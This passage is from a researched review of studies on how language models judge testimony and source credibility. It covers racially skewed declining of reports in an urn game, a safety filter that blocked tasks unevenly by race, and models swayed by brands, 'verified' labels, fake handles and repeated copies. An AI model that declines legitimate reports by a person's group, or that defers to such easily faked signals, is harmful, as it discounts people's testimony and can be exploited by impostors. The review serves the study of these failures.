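A model that states a reliability of exactly 0.5 has declined the report. In every configuration, at most 1.4% of sessions had a figure above 0.5 and up to 0.6. The models either chose 0.5 exactly or went well above it, which suggests that they first decided whether to assess the participant at all. If declining were simply extreme distrust, more of the figures would fall just above 0.5.

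The models might have declined because the prompt defined 0.5 as "no information". Arnold and colleagues removed the definition and ran the game again. The models declined less often, but they still answered exactly 0.5 in 11.7% of sessions and never answered between 0.5 and 0.6. They answered 0.5 for 27% of participants described as Black and 3% of those described as white.

In the main experiment, the gap was widest for Luna at high effort, which declined to assess 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. Each percentage covers 150 sessions, drawn from one description that gave race alone and four that combined race with sex and status. When Luna did assess participants, it rated those described as Black slightly more reliable on average (0.85, against 0.81 for those described as white).

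There is some reason to decline a stranger's report. Under Laplace's rule, a source with no track record starts at exactly 0.5, and many of the models' explanations mentioned the lack of a record. A hearer that declined every stranger's report would be consistent, though it would learn nothing from strangers who mostly tell the truth. Luna had no record for anyone in the game, yet it usually accepted reports from participants described as white.

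### What average trust hides

If a model declines a share π of a group's reports and gives the rest an average reliability of d, its average trust across all sessions is (1−π)d + π/2, which equals d − π(d−½). The last term, π(d−½), is the trust the group loses because the model declines some of its reports. Arnold and colleagues call this loss the *invisibilization deficit*, after a Latin American term for leaving Black and Indigenous people out of the categories a society uses to count its people.

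At high effort, Luna sometimes declined to assess participants, which lowered its average trust by 0.162 (0.46 × 0.35, before rounding) for Black-described participants and by 0.027 for white-described ones, a difference of 0.135. But when Luna did assess participants, it gave Black-described ones extra credit, which raised their average by about 0.04. Luna's average trust was therefore 0.69 for Black-described participants and 0.78 for white-described ones, a gap of 0.094.

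An audit that compared average trust would find this smaller gap and understate the loss from declined reports by almost a third. An audit that excluded the declined reports, as audits commonly do, would find that Luna slightly favours Black participants. Comparing averages would show no difference between the two male professors. Luna declined the Black professor 27% of the time and the white one 10%, but both averaged 0.77. Luna must therefore have given the Black professor about 0.87 when it assessed him, compared with 0.80 for the white one.

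The gap looks larger when measured by how far each report moved Luna's belief. If every assessed participant had received their group's average figure, the average step with urns split 70 to 30 would be 0.31 for participants described as Black and 0.46 for those described as white. Reports from participants described as Black would count about two-thirds as much, although all participants were equally honest.

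### Large differences between models

Not all of the other configurations shared Luna's pattern. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for participants described as Black. A positive number in the fourth column means that declining reduced trust in them more, and a negative number in the last column means that they were trusted less overall.

| Configuration | Declined | Trust when assessed | Extra loss from declining | Gap in average trust |
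|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, low effort | 34%, 13% | 0.84, 0.81 | 0.075 | −0.044 |
| Luna, high | 46%, 9% | 0.85, 0.81 | 0.135 | −0.094 |
| Terra, low | 35%, 47% | 0.99, 1.00 | −0.057 | +0.055 |
| Terra, high | 30%, 33% | 1.00, 1.00 | −0.017 | +0.017 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 76%, 73% | 0.93, 0.93 | 0.017 | −0.014 |
| Sonnet 5, low | 15%, 13% | 0.79, 0.77 | 0.011 | +0.013 |
| Sonnet 5, high | 39%, 29% | 0.78, 0.76 | 0.032 | −0.018 |
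| Opus 5, low | 0%, 0% | 0.92, 0.89 | 0 | +0.033 |
| Opus 5, high | 0%, 0% | 0.91, 0.86 | 0 | +0.050 |

Opus 5 never declined anyone in 1,320 sessions, but it gave participants described as Black more credit than those described as white, and it gave both groups more than the 0.8 they deserved. Terra treated almost every participant as either worthless or infallible, and at low effort it declined participants described as white more often than those described as Black. Haiku declined most participants in both groups. When race was the only detail, it declined "a Black participant" 90% of the time and "a white participant" 70% of the time, but it didn't decline Black participants more often when the description also gave sex and status.

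Fable 5.1 is missing from the table because a safety filter blocked 54% of its sessions before the model could answer. The filter blocked 66% of sessions with a participant described as Black and 41% of those with a participant described as white. Blocking a whole task is different from giving a report no weight, but in both cases the participant's report has no effect.

According to the paper's abstract, the bias grows with reasoning effort. This is true of Luna, which declined more Black-described participants and fewer white-described ones at high effort, but Terra's gap, which ran the other way, shrank from 12 points to 3. Models from two developers are a small sample, and the direction of the effect varies among them.

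### The reasons the models gave

Arnold and colleagues think the cause is training that discourages models from judging people by race or sex. A model can follow such a rule by ignoring the word "Black" and assessing the participant anyway, or by not assessing the participant at all. The second way is safer for the model because it can never produce an unequal estimate. In one session, Luna wrote that it did not adjust reliability for race, gender or profession and had no independent information about the participant's honesty, and it chose 0.5. In another, Opus wrote that it had no track record for a white participant but also no reason to discount the participant's word, and it chose 0.9.

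The explanations also depended on the word used for the participant. Luna at high effort mentioned identity in 65% of its explanations for declining "Black" participants. In Spanish, identity came up in 70% of the explanations for declining an *afrodescendiente* participant but in none for *negro*, the ordinary translation of "Black". This is consistent with models having learned a rule about certain words rather than about the groups they name.

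Other results are harder to explain this way. Luna at high effort declined participants described as "Indigenous" 67% of the time, more than any other group described by a single word, but mentioned identity in only 3% of its explanations. Participants described as left-handed or tall were also declined more often than those with no description. No fairness rule covers height, so some models may partly be reacting to any detail that seems out of place. The experiment also did not test models from before the later stages of training, which would have been the most direct way to check whether that training is responsible.

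### Warnings, instructions and checked reports

A developer who noticed the problem might warn the model to be careful. Arnold and colleagues told Luna, at low effort, that the participant's reports were not always accurate. The warning worked reasonably well when Luna assessed a participant, lowering its average trust from 0.83 to 0.77, close to the true value of 0.8. But Luna also declined more often, with the rate rising from 34% to 72% for participants described as Black and from 13% to 37% for those described as white, so the gap grew from 21 to 35 percentage points.

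When told to treat the description as irrelevant and assess the participant like any other, the model declined between 63% and 93% of each group, including participants with no description. The instruction was meant to stop the model from using the label, but it made the model discard most of the evidence.

A third approach changed the game so that the same participant made reports for twelve rounds. In each round, the reliability figure the model stated was scored as a forecast that the report was true. The score was 1 minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome was 1 for a true report and 0 for a false one. If a participant is right 80% of the time, always stating 0.8 scores 0.84 on average, more than any other fixed figure, while always stating 0.5 scores 0.75.

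Scoring alone mostly backfired. When Luna at low effort never learned whether the reports were true, it declined 97% to 100% of participants in the first round and then kept its forecast at 0.5. Sonnet and Terra also declined most participants. One possible reason is that a forecast of 0.5 guarantees a score of 0.75, while a forecast of 0.8 earns only 0.36 if the report is false. Haiku declined less often than it had without scoring, and Opus did not change.

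When the game also revealed the participant's chip after each round, the gap nearly disappeared. Luna's trust rose from 0.51 in the first round to 0.76 in the last for both Black-described and white-described participants. Laplace's rule would give about 0.75 after eleven checked reports. Opus's trust started higher, at 0.90 for the Black-described participant and 0.82 for the white-described one, and then fell.

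Arnold and colleagues ran this version on five configurations. By the last rounds, the racial gap in trust was below 0.02 in at least four of them (four according to the abstract, all five according to the results section). The comparison used only a few descriptions, so it doesn't show that "Indigenous" participants would catch up too. The experiment also had no version that revealed the truth without scoring, so it can't show whether the score contributed anything.

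This remedy works only if somebody can check the outcomes, and a person who makes a single report has no later rounds in which to recover. In the first round, Luna, Terra and Sonnet still declined 80% to 100% of participants, so their equal treatment did little to help people.

### A deficit caused by a rule against prejudice

*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) proposes measuring testimonial injustice by how far the credibility a speaker receives falls short of the speaker's reliability. In Luna's judgments at high effort, this shortfall was 0.11 for Black-described participants and 0.02 for white-described ones. The measure leaves out the hearer's motive, which is central to Fricker's account. Luna gave Black-described participants more credibility whenever it assessed them, so a low opinion of their honesty seems an unlikely cause. If Arnold and colleagues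 are right, a rule against prejudice caused the shortfall.

The deficit also isn't prejudice as defined earlier, at least in the repeated game, because evidence corrected it. A single round offered no evidence that could correct it, so the correction seen in the repeated game doesn't help a person whose only report the model ignores.

Other protective measures can have similar side effects. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters that remove undesirable text before training and three that block it when a model is in use. The filters wrongly flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans especially often. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that training meant to reduce bias had increased it in word-association tests. The trained models tended not to represent race internally when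 the context was ambiguous, which probably kept their safeguards from activating. Getting them to represent race more strongly reduced the bias. Luna had nearly the reverse problem, because it evidently detected the word "Black" and then discarded the report, but in both cases trying to ignore race did not produce equal treatment.

The urn game is artificial, and some of its features probably encouraged models to decline. The participant always said that the chip might not mean much. The prompt also included a direct question about how reliable a stranger was, with no basis for answering it, whereas a model handling a real call would usually just act on the report. Only one research team has run the experiment, so other teams need to confirm the size of Luna's gap.

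### Other studies of labelled speakers

The closest study of ordinary factual claims concerns gender. In *Unequal Verdicts*, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) asked six models whether 8,243 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were true. They changed only the speaker's job title, such as from "Assemblyman" to "Assemblywoman". The models changed 6.5% to 23.6% of their verdicts between the male and female versions. For example, GPT-4.1 Mini accepted a false claim that Abraham Lincoln tried to arm the slaves when it came from a "Male Judge" but rejected it when it came from a "Female Judge".

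Many of these changed verdicts could be noise. If a model calls a borderline statement false 80% of the time, two identical runs will give different verdicts 32% of the time. Chalehchaleh and colleagues ran every prompt five times but did not report how often verdicts changed when the title stayed the same. The net shift is more informative because random changes tend to cancel out. Llama 3.2 3B changed 23.6% of its verdicts, but the share of statements it called false was only 2.2 percentage points higher for male speakers. That share was 2.3 points higher for men in two other models, less than one point higher for women in another two, and not significantly different in GPT-4.1 Mini.

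Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, measured this noise. In a pilot, the part of their study closest to testimony, patients rated their own pain, for example as 9 out of 10, and four small models then estimated its true severity. Two models repeated the patient's number every time, and the others did so in 83% and 61% of responses. Race and sex made no difference to three models' estimates and almost none to the fourth's. Young and Matthews dropped the self-ratings from the main study because a copied number cannot reveal a bias. The copying is still evidence about whom models believe, since these models usually accepted the patient's rating regardless of race or sex.

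The main study removed the self-ratings and tested 17 models in 24 configurations. None of its 1,386 comparisons between patients was significant after correction for the number of tests. The few differences that survived a looser correction, within a single model, favoured Black patients. Changing the patient's identity altered the answer about as often as repeating the same question did. The study's estimates were less precise for opioid prescriptions than for pain ratings, so moderate differences in treatment remain possible.

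These results may differ from Luna's because Young and Matthews had the models rate the patient's pain numerically, but not the patient's honesty, so the models had no obvious way to reject the patient's word. They also did not test Luna or Terra.

When a model can check an answer for itself, the speaker's identity should not matter. In *Veracity Bias and Beyond*, Zhou and Di Eugenio (2025) had older models grade identical solutions from students of different stated races. GPT-4o's maths grades changed with the student's race in 17% of problems, but they also changed in 9% when only a meaningless placeholder varied. Claude 3 Sonnet's maths grades never changed.

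Models can also believe an account and still classify it differently depending on the genders of the people in it. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) swapped the genders of the writer and the partner in 475 Reddit posts about relationships. When the writer was a man, all four models identified abuse less often if his partner was a woman than if his partner was a man. Llama 4's rate was 31% with a female partner and 36% with a male partner. This difference may come from a stereotype about abusers rather than disbelief of the man. The study had no expert judgments to compare with, and its figures for Gemini 3 are identical for male couples and female couples in all ten categories, which looks like an error.

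Evidence on dialect is more indirect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that calling someone a dialect speaker produced more bias than showing the model text in dialect. It measured how models judged the person's traits and made decisions about them, not whether they believed what the person reported. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, also found that age, gender and religion affected how much money some models would lend or donate to a person. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) studied the opposite direction, how cues to a user's identity change the information the model gives them.

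In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models assign priorities to emergency calls that were identical except for one detail, such as whether the caller described the suspect as a Black man. These details mostly described people in the call rather than the caller, so the study does not directly test whether models discount a report because of who makes it. The details changed the priority mainly when the seriousness of the incident was unclear, and made little difference when the call described something like a stabbing in progress. The urn game gave no indication of whether the participant was honest, so it may show larger effects of identity than a call that contains details a model can assess.

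## Which signs of credibility move models?

A source's nationality is almost no help in judging whether a claim is true, but other features of a source can be a reasonable guide. A leading medical journal probably publishes fewer false claims about medicine than an unknown website does, and an analyst who reports a sample size has probably taken more care than one who gives only a number. Such features are *proxies* for reliability, meaning that they tend to accompany it. A model that doesn't know a source's track record often has only proxies to judge it by.

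### Names and brands

Khan and colleagues gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content, each under a different outlet's name, and asked which story showed higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with research papers under different journals' names and products from different online shops. The larger models had strong and mostly similar preferences, while the smallest had weak ones.

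Some of these preferences varied sensibly with the topic or product. Models chose the paper attributed to the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the papers were about medicine, but only 19% of the time for computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% of the time for groceries. One exception was *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal that ranked above a machine translation conference for papers on computational linguistics.

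A model's preference could also depend on how a source's name was written. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but in only 53% when it saw the organisation's handle on the social network X. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this weakness with a deceptive handle.

The researchers then replaced the names with credentials. Models consistently favoured journals with a higher H5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. They were less consistent about follower counts. GPT-4.1 Mini favoured news sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but sources with more followers when choosing between stories. Models also often reacted differently to an outlet's age and its founding year, although "170 years old" and "established in 1856" mean the same thing in 2026. Schuster and colleagues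 found a more consistent pattern with invented sources: all 13 of their models tended to believe newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Popularity is a doubtful sign of accuracy, since sensational accounts can also attract followers.

In Khan and colleagues' first test, the two stories had the same content and were equally true, so the source's name could only break a tie. The researchers also tested real articles, which differ in content, using 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that presents articles on each event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Models chose one of the three articles on each event. Showing the outlets' names noticeably changed their choices, and most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the names, models tended to choose right-leaning articles that carried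 a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. The names therefore had more influence than the articles' viewpoints. These results do not show whether the favoured outlets are more accurate.

Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect. Instructions that named something to look for worked better in a test with Amazon sellers. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 48% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price.

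### Websites in live search

A brand preference matters more if it leads a model to pass over a better option. Song and colleagues tested this with 4,822 requests in a study of web searches for products, hotels and papers. In live search, a model may choose one site more often because that site's items are better or appear higher on the page, so the researchers had to separate these advantages from the effect of the site.

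First, another model judged which of the user's requirements each item met, without seeing where the item came from. The researchers then paired items from different sites that met exactly the same requirements. They repeated each search with the list of results rotated, so that every item appeared once in every position. They gave each site a score estimating how much more often a model would select its items than those of an average site.

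All 12 models preferred Walmart and ten preferred Booking.com, but half avoided Expedia, another hotel site. Within the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had stronger preferences.

To see whether these preferences could outweigh quality, Song and colleagues paired items where one met all the requirements that the other did and one more. They looked at cases in which the model selected only one of the two. The worse item won 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and its rival came from a dispreferred one. With the sites the other way round, it won 2% of the time, and between two neutral sites it won 19% of the time. (These are medians across models and types of search.)

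The 68% may somewhat overstate the harm. The judging model saw only each item's title and a short extract, so it presumably counted some requirements as unmet only because the text didn't mention them. A model might reasonably guess that a good shop's item meets a requirement the listing leaves out. Items from preferred sites could also be better in ways the requirements didn't cover.

To rule out differences between the items as the cause, a second experiment swapped the web addresses of two items and left their text unchanged. Depending on the model, models were 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to select the same product when it was shown with a preferred site's address instead of a dispreferred one. The effect was 3 to 24 points for hotels and 9 to 21 for papers.

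Training is one possible explanation. In the experiment with invented shops, Song and colleagues trained models with *direct preference optimisation*, which makes the better of two responses more likely and so also rewards anything that tends to accompany it. The models learned to use a shop's name as a shortcut. The same training also reversed an existing preference for Amazon. After Amazon's name accompanied the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, models chose Amazon in 18% to 25% of pairs where the products were equally suitable.

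Models' preferences among websites in live search may have started as accurate averages, since sites whose items met more requirements tended to have higher preference scores. If so, the models are doing something like statistical discrimination, and the problem is that they apply a site's average to items they could judge individually.

Missing information seems to strengthen models' preferences for certain shops. When a listing gave no price, models sometimes wrote that they chose a preferred shop because it was usually cheap. Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both listings, which should have removed any need to guess. The preferred shop's share of selections fell from 88% to 59% with the small model Tulu 3 8B, but only from 96% to 94% with Qwen3.5 27B. Guesses about price therefore explain much of Tulu's preference but very little of Qwen's.

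### The look of rigour

Readers can partly check statistics and a description of methods, which makes them better proxies than a name in that respect. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models check them. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, and then gave their own. In one case, an investment team wanted to know a company's customer retention rate. The other two cases concerned the returns on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

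Only the message from one source, an analyst, varied. The analyst gave either a bare number or a sound description of the method with no statistics, valid statistics or impossible ones. In the impossible version of the customer case, the analyst reported 75% retention from 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. That sample should give an interval of roughly 73.3% to 76.7%, and the narrower interval would require about 8 million accounts. In the advertising case, the analyst reported a p-value of 0.00003, although the experiment's 14 regions could be split in only 3,432 ways, which makes 0.0003 the lowest possible value. In the disease case, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between two measurements too noisy to correlate above about 0.75.

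When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding valid statistics to the method moved the models' estimates further towards the analyst's. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of that extra shift. Yet the models could often identify the flaws when they reviewed the analyst's claim by itself. Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect fabricated statistics but don't use this ability when combining sources.

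The three cases support this conclusion to very different degrees. The table shows how often each model named the specific flaw when it saw the claim alone. It also shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, averaged over the six models. If the sources had equal influence, this share would be 25%.

| Case | Named the flaw (range across models) | Share with method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
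|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 95–100% | 42% | 60% | 47% |
| Advertising returns | 0–23% | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Disease prevalence | 20–97% | 65% | 74% | 79% |

In the retention case, where the flaw was easiest to see, the impossible interval added less than a third as much influence as the valid one. With Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, it added none. It should have reduced the analyst's influence, since an analyst who reports impossible numbers has either made a mistake or invented them. In the advertising case, the models mostly failed to find the flaw even in isolation, so they had no basis for discounting it. The disease case best supports Pradhan and Goley's conclusion. Five of the six models named the flaw at least 75% of the time in isolation, but the analyst influenced all six more with the impossible correlation than with the valid one.

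Models often relied on the analyst even when they identified a problem. In one retention trial, the analyst's estimate was 49% and the other sources averaged about 82%. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the analyst's interval seemed unrealistically precise, but still gave the analysis significant weight and settled on 52% to 55%.

When the analyst described an advanced method that didn't suit the task, most models gave the result little more credit than a bare number. They evidently respond to whether a method sounds right for the problem, which is a fairly good guide in published work, where impossible statistics are rare.

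Pradhan and Goley also tried three prompts. A general request to think critically had no meaningful effect. A request to verify the statistics, and a checklist naming the exact errors to look for, made some models rely less on impossible statistics, but those models generally relied less on valid ones too. The researchers call this blanket scepticism, but their checklist results suggest that the stronger models distinguished somewhat between the two. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (adopting the analyst's estimate), GPT-5.4's reliance on impossible statistics fell from 0.48 to 0.26, while its reliance on valid ones fell from 0.58 to 0.54. The checklist made two of the weaker models rely more on both kinds. In practice, someone would already have to know the errors to write such a checklist.

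### Titles, "verified" labels and citations

A professional title is a good proxy for credibility when it fits the question. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) added one line to exam questions saying that a person of a certain rank thought a particular answer was right. The 11 models tested generally followed the suggestion more as the rank rose, even when the suggestion was wrong. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly without an endorsement. It got 92% right when a board-certified physician endorsed the correct answer and 19% when the physician endorsed a wrong one.

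Whether this deference is a mistake depends on how often the physician is right. With these figures, the suggestion would help the model as long as the physician was right more than 48% of the time, which most physicians probably would be. The researchers also read each answer from the model's probabilities before it could reason, and a model that had worked through the question would need the suggestion less.

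The same model's reaction to a first-year medical student is harder to defend. In the paper's results table, the student's correct suggestions lowered the model's accuracy by 13 percentage points, while wrong ones lowered it by only 2. The model apparently treated the student's choice as evidence against that answer, which would make sense only if medical students did worse than random guessing.

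Schuster and colleagues found that academic titles had only a weak effect in a study with questions about things like the details of fictional buildings. A title is little evidence of who is right on such questions, so the two results suggest that the relevance of a person's expertise has some effect on models' judgments.

Relevance can also mislead models. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* repeats, with models, an experiment in which people rated deliberately meaningless statements as more credible when they came from a scientist than from a spiritual leader. The models instead rated the spiritual leader as more credible on the original statements. When the statements used the vocabulary of physics, the spiritual leader lost credibility, while the scientist's rating changed little. The models gave higher ratings for a match between the speaker's role and the style of the words.

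A label can sway models even if it names nobody. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note to trivia questions that attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source". With the note, seven of eight models got wrong 45% to 88% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave no more wrong answers than before. More hesitant wording had less effect. The word "verified" is a poor sign of credibility because anybody can write it, and the prompt includes no information about who checked the answer or how.

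The note usually swayed models more than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. In three models, Kumar and Chopra suppressed an internal pattern associated with the source's endorsement. This cut agreement with the wrong source by 65 to 80 percentage points but affected agreement with the user much less. Training a model to resist mistaken users may therefore leave it just as likely to agree with a mistaken web page.

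Citations have less predictable effects. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) attached real or invented citations to true and false claims and tested seven models. On average across all claims, adding any citation raised the error rate. The rate was highest for true claims with invented citations, at 3 to 22 percentage points more than for true claims without citations. On false claims, invented citations reduced errors in three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and increased them in three others. The prestige of the cited journal and the origin of the author's surname made almost no difference.

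Khurana and colleagues describe the rise in errors on true claims as a failure under pressure from authority. But a model that defers to a citation should be more willing to accept the claim it supports. Rejecting a true claim looks more like suspicion, and there were some grounds for it, because half of the invented citations came from a different field than the claim. On true and false legal claims combined, DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 7% when the citation was also legal and on 36% when it came from another field. A human reader might well be suspicious of a chemistry journal cited for a point of law too. Still, a bad citation is weak evidence that the claim is false, and should only remove the support it seemed to offer.

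### Several reports that agree

Agreement between independent sources is strong evidence, but sources often agree because one copied another. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. They then showed four models news reports making false claims about invented people. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted.

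| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so they had no way to recognise the lies. Extra copies made Llama and Phi-4 much more likely to accept a claim, and the note made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note, and its acceptance rate dropped to zero. Three reprints of one story are worth as much as one report, which this model accepted 64% of the time, so it was declining the report altogether.

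Schuster and colleagues tested repetition separately from the number of sources, using conflicting claims from a government body and social media. The models preferred the social media claim when it appeared twice from the same user, but not when it appeared once under the names of two different users. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text, which adds no evidence, and largely ignored the second source, which might have added some. Fine-tuning a small model reduced the bias toward repeated text by up to 79%.

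In some studies, repeating evidence has little effect on models. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models heavily discount exact repetitions. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), the prompt explained where each report came from. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5 27B's choices by 2 percentage points, and having a second person pass on the same evidence changed them by 6. When the second person had separate evidence, the change was 59 points for Qwen, 75 for GPT-5.4 and 42 for GPT-6 Sol. Models can apparently distinguish repeated from separate evidence when the origins are clear, but changing the order of the text alone moved Qwen's choices by 44 points.

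Counting several reports from one source as a single report can also be wrong. Suppose one agency issues three reports that agree, each with a 65% chance of being right. By the calculations in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), they should raise a 50% belief to 86% if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the three reports are worth 1.7 independent ones and should raise the belief to 74%. At a correlation of 0.6, they are worth 1.3 and should raise it to 69%. If they are exact copies, they are worth one report and should raise it to 65%.

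Shao and colleagues told models to count each source once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, which made their answers worse when the errors were independent. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with independent errors but improved when the reports were copies. A developer who wants to prevent double counting therefore needs to know how the reports are related and how the model was already combining them.

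### From useful proxy to credibility excess

A proxy is useful only while it is more common among accurate sources than inaccurate ones. Suppose 60% of accurate reports include a confidence interval, compared with 20% of inaccurate ones. An interval has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it should raise a model's belief that a report is accurate from 50% to 75%. If the writers of inaccurate reports start adding intervals just as often, the ratio falls to 1, and the belief should stay at 50%. A model that still raises it to 75% is giving those reports a credibility excess.

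When models trust a sign of credibility, people have a reason to fake it, and some signs are much easier to fake than others. Typing "verified" or a narrow confidence interval takes seconds, while building up a journal's citations takes years. A prompt can misstate a journal's citation record, but a model with web access can look it up.

Fame has a different weakness, because relying on it can hide the evidence that would correct a model's judgment. A new shop with excellent products has no reputation, so a model that relies on reputation will rarely select it. Song and colleagues point out that if models' selections feed back into training, existing preferences could grow stronger. A preference that was accurate on average at first could then persist after it stopped being accurate, much like a prejudice.

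Better information about a specific case should override even an accurate proxy. Suppose 80% of one shop's products fit a customer's budget, compared with 60% of another's. If neither listing shows a price, the first shop is the sensible choice. But if only the second listing shows a price, and it is within the budget, the second product is the better choice, because it is nearly 100% likely to fit the budget and the first is only 80% likely to. A model that still chooses the first shop is giving too much weight to the shop's name.

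## Do models trust sources in proportion to their reliability?

A model that keeps choosing a famous shop may be using fame as a reasonable guide to quality, or it may be giving the shop credit for fame alone. To tell which, researchers need a measure of reliability that doesn't come from the model. They have used outside ratings of news sites, percentages stated in the prompt and records of past answers.

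### News sites with outside scores

For *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) ran a test called Learn2Discern on 13 models in about 670,000 trials. A model first gives a numerical answer to a question, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. It then reads that a particular news site gave a certain number, and answers again. The site's number is the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, regardless of which site is named.

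The 132 sites range from unreliable to well regarded and from obscure to famous. Their reliability scores combine several existing sets of ratings, which broadly agree with one another.

The main measure, *source discernment*, is the rank correlation between a site's reliability and how far the model moved from its first answer. It would be 1 if more reliable sites always moved the model further, and 0 if reliability made no difference. A second measure is how often the more reliable site moved the model further in pairs of trials with the same question and multiplier but different sites. Ties count as half, so chance is 50%. *Truth discernment* is the correlation between how far the model moved and how much closer the site's number was to the truth than the model's own. The last measure is how often a model kept a correct answer after hearing a wrong one. The table shows six of the 13 models.

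| Model | Source discernment | More reliable site moved it further | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | 51% | −0.25 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.019 | 51% | −0.007 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 52% | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 52% | 0.08 | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 52% | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 51% | 0.22 | 92% |

Across all the models, how far a model moved had a correlation of 0.03 with a site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Ashkinaze and colleagues are right that models rely on popularity about twice as much as on reliability, but both effects are tiny. Popularity accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in how far models moved, and reliability for about 0.1%.

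The researchers also conclude that newer and larger models were better at recognising accurate claims but not at weighing sources, though their comparisons were slightly mixed. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had significantly higher source discernment than their "mini" versions, but GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5 mini and worse than GPT-4o. GPT-5, from 2025, was among the newest models tested, so the figures are little evidence about the models companies offer now.

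Even a sensible model might get low figures. The correlation pools questions whose answers differ enormously in size, so a model might change its answer by billions on a question about national income and by three points on a question about a percentage, whichever site is named. The paired comparison avoids this problem, but it counts pairs in which neither site changed the model's answer as ties, and models did not change their answers in 48% of trials. The scores also rate sites as news sources in general, and a site that slants its political coverage could still copy a World Bank figure correctly. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that a site's credibility can depend on the claim, but ratings that detailed do not exist on a large scale.

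The same noise affects both correlations, so none of this explains why popularity had the larger effect. A model might also discount a site's answer as hearsay, because the prompt only asserts what the site said. To check this, the researchers told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that the models themselves had searched the web and found the site's answer. Source discernment stayed below 0.04 and was not distinguishable from zero.

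### Rating a site and using the rating

A model could fail this test because it lacks information about which sites are reliable, or because it has that information but doesn't use it. Ashkinaze and colleagues separated these failures by prompting the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving its new answer.

The models' ratings of the sites correlated moderately with the outside scores (0.41). The researchers cite two earlier studies that also found moderate agreement between model and human ratings of news sources. As in *Brand-as-Memory*, agreement with human ratings is only indirect evidence that a model knows which sites are accurate.

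How far the models moved their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.089 with the outside scores. The first correlation couldn't reach 1 in practice, because movement also depends on how far the site's number is from the model's first answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues treat 1 as attainable when they infer that models apply their ratings incompletely.

The 0.46 could also be too high. The models rated each site after seeing its number, so an absurd number may have lowered both the rating and the movement, even if the site's reputation had no effect. The other figures are weak evidence for this. If the outside scores were related to movement only through the models' ratings, multiplying the correlation between outside scores and ratings by the correlation between ratings and movement should give about 0.19, twice the observed 0.089.

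Other prompts had different effects:

- Asking for a rating first improved source discernment, though only to 0.089.
- Telling the model to treat the task as Bayesian updating also improved source discernment, but models then moved too readily. They abandoned more correct answers and got worse at telling helpful claims from harmful ones.
- Asking the model whether its first answer was correct made it better at keeping correct answers.
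- Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved two of the measures related to truth.

Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend adding such instructions to systems that search the web. The instructions are easy to add, but a developer would have to choose which failure matters most, and even with the best prompts, models are still far from weighting sites by reliability.

### A percentage in the prompt

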